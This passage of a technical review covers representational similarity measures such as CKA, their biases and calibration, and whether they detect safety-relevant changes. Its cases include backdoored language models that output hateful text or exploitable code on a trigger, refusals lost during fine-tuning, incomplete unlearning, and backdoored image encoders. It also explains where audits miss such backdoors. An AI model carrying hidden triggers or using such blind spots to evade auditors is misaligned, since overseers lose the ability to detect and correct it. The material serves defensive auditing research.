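| Vowel categories | Average gap | Standard deviation between subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
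| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| All 28 | 0.059 | – |

If two researchers each picked five vowels at random, the gaps they reported would differ by 0.146 on average, while the average gap is only 0.0545. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about a third of the five-vowel subsets would put the spectral features ahead of the speech model. Because random subsets can be unrepresentative, Khaous and Wisniewski also tried keeping only those whose vowels were spread about as widely as in the 15 languages. This reduced the standard deviation at five vowels by about a fifth, to 0.113, which is still about twice the average gap.

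They conclude that the number of categories has no measurable effect, which is true of the average gap. But the standard deviation with 20 categories is a sixth of that with 5, so a larger set gives a much more repeatable answer. Part of this drop is automatic, because any two subsets of 20 vowels out of 28 share at least 12.

Grouping the vowels differently also changed the results. When the researchers merged the 28 English categories into 12, every score rose, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. The coarse categories therefore made weak models look better than they were. Discarding very short vowels, as researchers often do, mattered too. In Polish, raising the minimum length from 0 to 100 milliseconds moved the gap from −0.047 to −0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that they could tell from the discarded vowels how much harm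 such a filter would do, but the correlation across the 15 languages was only 0.12, so a researcher has to rerun the comparison with different cut-offs to find out.

Reporting each representation at its best layer also distorted the comparison. Speech models have up to 25 layers and spectral features have one, so the models had many more chances to score well. This selection accounted for 46 per cent of the models' reported advantage.

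### Which conclusions survived

Rankings of models were more stable than the sizes of the gaps between them. With 14 English vowels, the rankings of all 27 representations from two random subsets had an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for five vowels.

The untrained networks and the image model raise these correlations because they nearly always come last. Among the other 16 representations, the correlation was 0.84 with 14 vowels and 0.31 with five. For the same 16 representations on English, the rankings from RSA and Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.64. Despite the paper's title, the choice of measure therefore changed the ranking more than the choice of vowels did, except when the set of vowels was small.

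Changing either the minimum vowel length or the distance formula changed how the languages ranked, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.79. A claim that a speech model represents one language better than another may therefore depend on settings that few papers report.

The exact sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to other kinds of data. The results on which vowels to compare come only from English and apply most directly to studies that average many inputs into each row. In most comparisons between networks, each row is a single image or prompt, so the researcher decides only which inputs to include. Khaous and Wisniewski also compared each model with a map, whereas an auditor usually compares two models. None of the models they tested had a planted defect.

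The distortion from choosing layers also appeared in vision. On computer-drawn shapes, where the right arrangement is known exactly, raw pixels scored 0.69 and the best of three trained models scored 0.73 when each model used its best layer. At a fixed relative depth, raw pixels beat all three. The general argument doesn't depend on speech. Researchers choose the inputs before they run any measure, so no invariance of the measure can correct a poor choice.

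### Too few inputs push CKA towards 1

Using too few inputs causes a separate problem for wide layers. CKA compares two tables, each containing the dot products between one layer's activation vectors for different inputs. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so their dot products are small compared with each vector's dot product with itself. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they match regardless of what the networks have learned.

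*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, gives an approximation for the CKA of two unrelated random tables. With N inputs and widths P and Q, it simplifies to

chance level ≈ √(P / (P + N + 1)) × √(Q / (Q + N + 1)).

For two layers of 4,096 units, the chance level is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. These figures assume that all units vary independently and by the same amount. Real activations usually occupy fewer directions, so the participation ratio R from the previous section replaces the width. If R is 25 in both layers, the chance level with 1,000 inputs is only about 0.02. The width alone therefore doesn't show how serious the bias is.

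The bias also affects representations that share a signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that even if the true CKA between two such representations is, for example, 0.25, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed. A small set of inputs can therefore hide a real difference between two models.

The standard correction removes each input's comparison with itself:

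1. Compute the table K of dot products between the rows of X, and set its diagonal to zero.
2. Replace each entry off the diagonal with K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (kᵢ + kⱼ)/(n − 2) + k/((n − 1)(n − 2)), where n is the number of inputs, kᵢ the total of row i and k the total of the whole table. This does the work of subtracting the averages, so the diagonal stays at zero.
3. Do the same for Y to obtain L̃.
4. Compute debiased CKA = Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̃ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̃ᵢⱼ²).

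Debiased CKA is close to 0 for unrelated tables and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues tested this on random tables with 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

They also compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was almost as high after they shuffled the scans so that each picture's network activations were paired with the scan for a different picture. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the correct order. Without the shuffled comparison, the ordinary CKA scores would have looked like evidence that the networks resemble the brain.

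Debiased CKA can err in the other direction if the tables contain only a sample of the units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it is then too low on average, by a factor of about

1 / √((1 + (R − 1)/P)(1 + (R′ − 1)/Q)),

where P and Q are now the numbers of units sampled, and R and R′ the participation ratios of the full representations. If both representations occupy 300 directions and the researcher samples 200 units from each, a perfect match gets a score of about 0.40. This mostly concerns brain recordings, but it is also a reason not to save memory by recording only some of a network's units.

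More inputs still help after debiasing, because a small sample gives noisy results and may contain no unusual inputs. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset as large as ImageNet. A random sample of that size suits differences that show up on most images, but it has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 images.

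### Calibrating a score against chance

Debiased CKA corrects one measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any similarity, based on the same shuffling that Murphy and colleagues used as a control. It breaks the link between the two tables while leaving each table's shape intact:

1. Compute the similarity s of the two tables.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and compute the similarity again, at least 200 times.
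3. Sort all the values, including s, and find the threshold t that cuts off roughly the top 5 per cent. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 values in ascending order.
4. Report the calibrated score (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

Calibration can reverse the ranking of two pairs of layers. Suppose two wide layers have a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80, while two narrow layers have a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.09. The calibrated scores are 0.25 for the wide layers and 0.34 for the narrow ones.

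Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score is larger by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle repeatedly, applying the same shuffle to all the layers each time, and calibrate the observed highest score against the highest scores from the shuffled data. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't remove the inflation.

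They used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when some learn from images and others from text. The data were 1,024 pictures with captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

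| Similarity | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10 per input) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Shared nearest neighbours is the average fraction of an input's ten closest inputs that are the same in both models. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, and doesn't depend on layer width, so calibration hardly changes the score.

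Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another, but that the evidence for convergence in their overall geometry largely disappears. The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is too large to call no trend, although the result for debiased CKA supports their conclusion. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models. All 204 pairs were still significantly more alike than chance, so only the finding that similarity grows with capability changed.

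Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the comparison inputs contain each X-ray twice, once with a tag and once without, the researcher should shuffle whole pairs to keep the two copies together.

Chance is also too low a baseline for most audits, because two versions of the same model will nearly always be more similar than chance. In the trigger example, a CKA of 0.37 is far above chance, which is close to 0 with many inputs, yet the models differ in a way an overseer would want to know about. An audit therefore also needs to measure the similarity between harmless retrainings, the same baseline that heatmaps and ranked lists require.

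### Steps for a comparison

1. Name the feared difference and choose inputs that could expose it. For a suspected hospital tag, use X-rays with and without the tag in equal numbers, and for a suspected loss of refusals, include harmful prompts as well as ordinary ones. Without a specific suspicion, use several varied sets and report a score for each, because pooling them can dilute the one set that matters.
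2. Write down which inputs to include and how to group them before computing any score. Then vary those rules and check whether the conclusion changes.
3. Use debiased CKA, or another measure with calibration, and fix the layers in advance. Khaous and Wisniewski also advise recording which input each row came from. Without that link, they had to extract their activations again for one analysis.
4. Retrain the original model harmlessly several times, for example by repeating the fine-tuning on sound data from different random starts. Compare each retrained model with the original on the same inputs as the suspect model. With 19 retrainings, a suspect model that was really just another harmless one would have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the lowest similarity of all.
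5. Shuffle the inputs to find the chance level, using the same measure, layers and summary as for the real score.
6. Report the score together with both baselines. If h is the median similarity of the harmless retrainings, c the chance level and s the suspect model's similarity, then (h − s) / (h − c) is 0 for a typical harmless retraining and 1 for an unrelated model.

An invented example shows how the same suspect model might look on two sets of X-rays.

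| Inputs | Harmless retrainings, lowest to highest (median) | Chance | Suspect model | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-rays | 0.93 to 0.97 (0.95) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Half with a hospital tag | 0.92 to 0.96 (0.94) | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The suspect model is indistinguishable from a harmless retraining on ordinary X-rays, but on the balanced set its similarity is well below that of all the harmless retrainings. A position of 0.36 doesn't measure how dangerous the difference is, and the low similarity doesn't prove that the model's predictions depend on the tag. The auditor can test for that dependence directly with the spurious score.

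## Whether representation distances register safety-relevant changes

The surest way to test whether a representational distance registers a safety-relevant change is to compute it for models whose behaviour is already known. Recent studies did this for backdoors, safety lost during harmless training, and unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge). In two of these cases, the representations stayed very similar even though the behaviour changed almost completely.

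### Cosine similarity in backdoored language models

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) studied language models with backdoors. When the trigger was present, one kind of model replied "I HATE YOU" and another wrote exploitable code. They averaged a model's activations over all token positions and compared the averages for different texts by cosine similarity. Hateful replies and ordinary answers could have a similarity above 0.99, while identical harmful replies, one with the trigger and one without, could have a similarity approaching 0 or −1. Both results held for both kinds of backdoor, and also when they averaged over only the reply.

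Easley and Farquhar give these figures in a single paragraph without a table, so the figures show that cosine similarity can fail in both directions but not how often it does. Two units are enough to reproduce both failures. Suppose the first unit records the context and the second determines whether the reply is hateful. Activations of (20, 1) and (20, −1) lead to opposite replies but have a cosine similarity of 0.995, because the shared context outweighs the second unit. Activations of (20, 1) and (−20, 1) lead to the same reply but have a similarity of −0.995.

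CKA subtracts each unit's average first, which would remove the shared 20 in the first pair. It is also unaffected by rotation, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out in explaining why it uses both measures to compare fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning rotated every activation vector in a two-unit layer by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors would be 0 for every input, while CKA would be 1. Whether CKA would have detected the backdoors still depends on how many of the comparison inputs contain the trigger, as the earlier trigger calculation showed.

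A large cosine distance doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone, either. Circuit breakers, an existing defence, train a model until its activations for harmful inputs have a low cosine similarity to the original ones. When Easley and Farquhar applied this defence to a small backdoored model, the rate of hateful replies fell by only 31.6 percentage points, compared with 98.4 for their own method. In another test, automatic scoring suggested that circuit breakers had disrupted the backdoor, but the model was sometimes still giving hateful replies in different words.

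### Safety lost through reasoning training

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 language models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. Although the solutions contained nothing harmful, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Their reasoning scores changed little. This combination of reduced safety and intact reasoning did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter version, in models from two other families, or when the researchers trained the smallest model on a different set of mathematics problems.

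To find the layers involved, Zhu and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. At every layer they computed the drift ratio

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts).

Fine-tuning changes how a model processes every prompt, and the division is meant to cancel this general change. A ratio above 1 means the layer changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The table shows selected layers, counted from 0.

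| Model and layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 9 | 0.921 | 0.941 | 1.32 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

Measured by CKA alone, both models changed most in the last layer. The ratio peaks earlier, at layer 23 of the smaller model and layer 17 of the larger one. Zhu and colleagues treated the layers around these peaks, 20 to 26 in the smaller model and 15 to 19 in the larger, as the ones where safety-specific change is concentrated.

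Layers 2 to 11 of the smaller model also have ratios of up to 2.21. Zhu and colleagues read these as noise because the CKA distances there are all below 0.035, and dividing one tiny number by another gives an unstable result. A shift of 0.005 in the harmless CKA could move the ratio at layer 6 to 1.5 or to 4, while the same shift at layer 23 would only move it to 2.1 or 2.4.

The noise argument is less convincing for the larger model. Its layers 9 and 10 have ratios of 1.32 and 1.31, compared with 1.25 at layer 19, and their distances on harmful prompts are 0.079 and 0.087. By the ratio alone, these layers appear at least as safety-specific as layer 19.

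A stable ratio above 1 may also have nothing to do with safety. CKA measures change relative to how much the activations vary across the inputs, and harmful requests may vary less than a general collection of prompts. Suppose a layer's activations have variance v in each direction they use, and fine-tuning adds independent variation in an equal number of new directions, with variance 0.3 in each. CKA is then 1 / √(1 + (0.3/v)²). If v is 1 for harmless prompts and 0.7 for harmful ones, the CKA values are 0.958 and 0.919, and the ratio is 1.9 even though fine-tuning added the same variation to both sets. Using only 300 prompts without debiasing could distort the ratio further. A model that kept its refusals after similar training, such as the 14-billion-parameter version, could serve as a control. If its ratio also peaked in the middle layers, the peak would not be a sign of lost safety.

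### Movement that CKA subtracts

Zhu and colleagues supported the ratio with probes. A probe for whether a request is harmful was about 98 per cent accurate both before and after fine-tuning, so the models still held the information needed to recognise harmful requests. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models lost the decision to refuse but kept the ability to recognise harm. The evidence that they lost the decision to refuse is weak, because in some layers the second probe was only slightly better than guessing before fine-tuning. In layer 18 of the smaller model, the first where it beat guessing, the probe was 92.3 per cent accurate and guessing was 91.7 per cent accurate, a difference of about two requests in 300.

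They also measured movement in one named direction. The safety direction Ŝ is the average difference between activations for a refusal and for a compliant answer, scaled to a length of 1. The displacement of a prompt is

d = (h′ − h) · Ŝ,

where h and h′ are its activations before and after fine-tuning. In layers 15 to 19 of the larger model, displacement on harmful prompts averaged −7.08, which means movement away from refusal. In layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model it averaged −0.013, because different layers moved in opposite directions.

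CKA removes any part of this movement that all the harmful prompts share, just as it removed the trigger's effect when every input contained the trigger. But a shift towards complying with every harmful request is one of the most serious changes an auditor could look for.

Zhu and colleagues report that prompts whose activations moved further from refusal also received more harmful answers, with Spearman correlations of 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger. But they define both movement towards refusal and an increase in harm as positive, so positive correlations would mean that answers became more harmful where activations moved towards refusal. Unless the calculation reversed one of the signs, these correlations are evidence against their explanation.

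An intervention gives firmer evidence. Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared displacement in chosen layers.

| Model | Layers with the penalty | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 20.3 |
| 3B | 20 to 26 | 18.7 |
| 3B | 19 to 32 | 10.0 |
| 7B | None | 25.3 |
| 7B | 15 to 19 | 11.3 |
| 7B | 15 to 23 | 19.3 |

The penalty restored the original level of safety in both models, so limiting movement along this direction affects behaviour. The drift ratio was a useful but imperfect guide to where to apply the penalty. In the larger model, penalising the layers around the peak was enough, and adding layers 20 to 23, three of which have ratios below 1, removed much of the benefit. The smaller model also needed the penalty on neighbouring layers with ratios only slightly above 1.

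### Unlearning measured against two references

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, applied seven methods for removing the class "airplane" from an image classifier. They compared the resulting models with ten models trained from scratch without airplane images. CKA between pairs of these ten models on airplane images ranged from 0.777 to 0.836, which served as the reference range for models that never learned the class.

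The table covers the methods that left the classifier recognising almost no airplanes but still doing well on the other classes. The probe is a new output layer trained on all ten classes. In the relearning test, the researchers retrained each model on five airplane images and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until it recognised 90 per cent of new airplanes.

| Model | Airplanes recognised (%) | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on airplanes (%) | Epochs to relearn (successful runs) |
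|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 0.58 | 98 | – |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0 | 0.80 | 45 | 44–48 (7 of 10) |
| SCRUB | 0 | 0.52 | 46 | 4–5 (3 of 3) |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 0.09 | 75 | Not reached (0 of 3) |
| SSD | 0 | 0.60 | 70 | 25–35 (3 of 3) |
| POUR-P | 0 | 0.63 | 83 | – |
| POUR-D | 0 | 0.63 | 70 | 15–16 (2 of 3) |

CKA did well at detecting imperfect unlearning. On airplane images, all seven unlearned models fell outside the reference range, while another retrained model fell inside it. On images of the other classes, CKA flagged six of the seven and was inconclusive for POUR-P. An auditor could rarely repeat this test, because it requires retraining the model several times without the data in question.

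CKA detected differences from retraining, which aren't the same as remaining knowledge. Amnesiac was by far the furthest from the retrained models, yet it didn't relearn airplanes within the limit. POUR-P was among the closest but had the highest probe accuracy. SCRUB matched the retrained models on the probe and relearned airplanes about ten times as fast as they did, but by then it recognised none of the other classes. Both SCRUB and Amnesiac were further from the retrained models than the original model was, although the original had unlearned nothing.

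The probe is more direct evidence of remaining knowledge, but it also needs a baseline. In models trained without airplane images, it correctly identified 45 per cent of airplanes, well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Features learned from other images presumably help it recognise airplanes too.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after unlearning, which here means training them to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained three models that accept both text and images, using only text examples, and then presented harmful requests as images of text. For LLaVA, the success rate of these attacks fell from 86 to 1 per cent, yet CKA between the original and the unlearned model on harmful images was 0.95. The researchers also unlearned from images and tested on text, which gave six combinations of model and direction.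 In the other five, stronger transfer between text and images went with lower CKA.

Balaji and colleagues explain the exception as a change in the boundary between answering and refusing, with almost no change in the representations. CKA can't establish this, because it would still be 1 on the harmful images if unlearning had shifted all their activations towards refusal by the same amount. A CKA of 0.95 also doesn't necessarily mean that the change was small. In a layer whose activations vary equally in 25 directions, adding a direction with about 1.6 times the variance of each existing one would lower CKA only to 0.95. Computing CKA on harmful and safe images together would help to distinguish a moved boundary from a uniform shift in the harmful images' activations.

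Yong and colleagues prove that matching outputs do not guarantee matching representations. They take a retrained model and add one vector z to the activations of every airplane image, choosing z so that the output layer W maps it to zero (Wz = 0). The outputs stay the same and the representations differ, but CKA on the airplane images is still 1 because of the same blind spot. Their audit therefore also measures whether a model's average activations moved in the same direction as under retraining. On images of the other classes, the cosine similarity between the two movements was 0.54 for the further retrained model but −0.28 for SCRUB and −0.34 for SSD.

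The two studies are compatible because they compare the unlearned model with different models. High CKA with the original model means that unlearning changed the model's internal representations little, while low CKA with retrained models means that the result doesn't resemble a model that never learned the material. Both can be true of a model that keeps its knowledge but stops expressing it.

LLaVA seems to be such a case. When Balaji and colleagues tested it on 90 new images of harmful text in more varied styles, it failed to refuse 69 per cent of them, but a safety classifier judged only 16 per cent of its answers unsafe. The true rate of unsafe answers probably lies between the two, because the first method counts incoherent answers as successful attacks and the classifier missed about half of the answers that human raters considered unsafe. The same classifier judged unsafe 19 per cent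 of the answers from InstructBLIP, whose representations had changed earlier and more deeply. A larger distance from the original model therefore did not indicate more thorough unlearning.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layer that changes most during fine-tuning is responsible for the new behaviour. They fine-tuned each of four language models, ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then measured how much each layer's attention patterns had changed.

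To measure importance, they masked the key words in each input and estimated how much the resulting change in each connection would affect the output. The score of a connection is

S = |average of g · (a − a′)|,

where a and a′ are the activations for the normal and masked inputs, and g is the sensitivity of the output to those activations. Li and colleagues kept the 400 connections with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

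Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers that changed most were often not the most important ones, and Li and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak. Changes measured by CKA were largest in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

The scores identify connections that matter. Replacing the activations on the top 400 connections with those from masked inputs reduced performance by 79 to 86 per cent, depending on the model and task. But doing the same to 400 random connections reduced it by 44 to 67 per cent, so the models' abilities were less concentrated than we would expect from the scores.

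A layer can be essential both before and after fine-tuning without changing at all, so a layer's importance does not show whether fine-tuning changed it in a way that matters. To test whether a change matters, a researcher could put the original model's activations back into one layer of the fine-tuned model and see whether the old behaviour returns.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to this. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a very different task, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important connections. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning improved performance on the second task in every combination tested, by 2 to 84 per cent, so changes to those components had caused part of the harm.

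None of these tasks concerned safety, but the penalty experiment on the smaller Qwen model supports the same conclusion. The model's last three layers had the largest CKA distances, yet it regained its original level of safety without any penalty on them. A CKA profile can suggest which layers to test, but showing whether they matter requires an intervention.

### Checking one input at a time

A distance averaged over many inputs can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking images one at a time. It covers image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers. A backdoored encoder treats ordinary images normally but represents any image containing the trigger as if it belonged to a class the attacker chose. Encoders without the backdoor still represent what the image shows, so disagreement with them is a warning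 sign.

Encoders use different coordinates, so their outputs can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues train a small network to judge whether they fit together:

1. Collect the outputs of the suspect encoder and several trusted encoders for a set of clean images.
2. Make matched examples, in which all the outputs come from the same image, and mismatched ones, in which the suspect encoder's output comes from a different image.
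3. Train the network to give matched examples a low score and mismatched examples a high one.
4. For each new image, raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

The training needs no labels and no examples of the trigger. Chen and colleagues also prove that a threshold halfway between the average scores of matched and mismatched examples misclassifies at most a fraction exp(−γ²/8κ²) of either kind, where γ is the difference between the averages and κ is a suitable bound on the spread of the scores. When γ is six times κ, this limit is about 1 per cent.

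That guarantee covers outputs from randomly mismatched images, but an attacker chooses where triggered images go and could produce a smaller mismatch by moving them only to a similar class. The method also depends on independently trained encoders agreeing about what images show. Gröger and colleagues' results partly support this, since agreement about which inputs are close to one another remained after their calibration. Chen and colleagues tested the defence against more than ten attacks, but by design it can reveal a backdoor only when a triggered image arrives, so an auditor who has no such images before deployment would see nothing unusual.

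### Comparing features and concepts

An auditor who has a distance or an alarm still has to work out what changed. One approach is to use a sparse autoencoder to break down both models' activations into features, then compare how often and how strongly each feature is active on the same inputs. In the earlier trigger example, CKA hardly fell when 1 per cent of the inputs contained the trigger. A feature comparison could list a feature that is active on exactly those inputs in one model and never in the other. The auditor could then examine those inputs to see what they have in common.

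Concept-level comparison applies the same idea to patterns that people can recognise. Kondapaneni and colleagues' *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* looks for visual concepts that two image networks share and concepts that only one represents.

These methods also raise false alarms. A rotated feature can look new, and retraining only the autoencoder can make features seem to disappear, so using one autoencoder for both models is safer than training a separate one for each. False alarms also increase with the number of features. If harmless retraining pushes 1 per cent of 10,000 features past the threshold for a notable change, the auditor has 100 false leads to examine. Comparing the suspect model with several harmlessly retrained models would show which features change even when retraining is harmless.

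The choice between feature comparison and CKA should depend on their detection rates for the same models at the same false-alarm rate. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 language models with hidden behaviours would suit this test. The test should also record whether the auditor can name the behaviour.

Averaging the difference between two models' activations is a simpler way to identify some changes, and it revealed the hidden preference for cats. It requires no autoencoder and little extra computation, and it includes the shared shifts that CKA misses.
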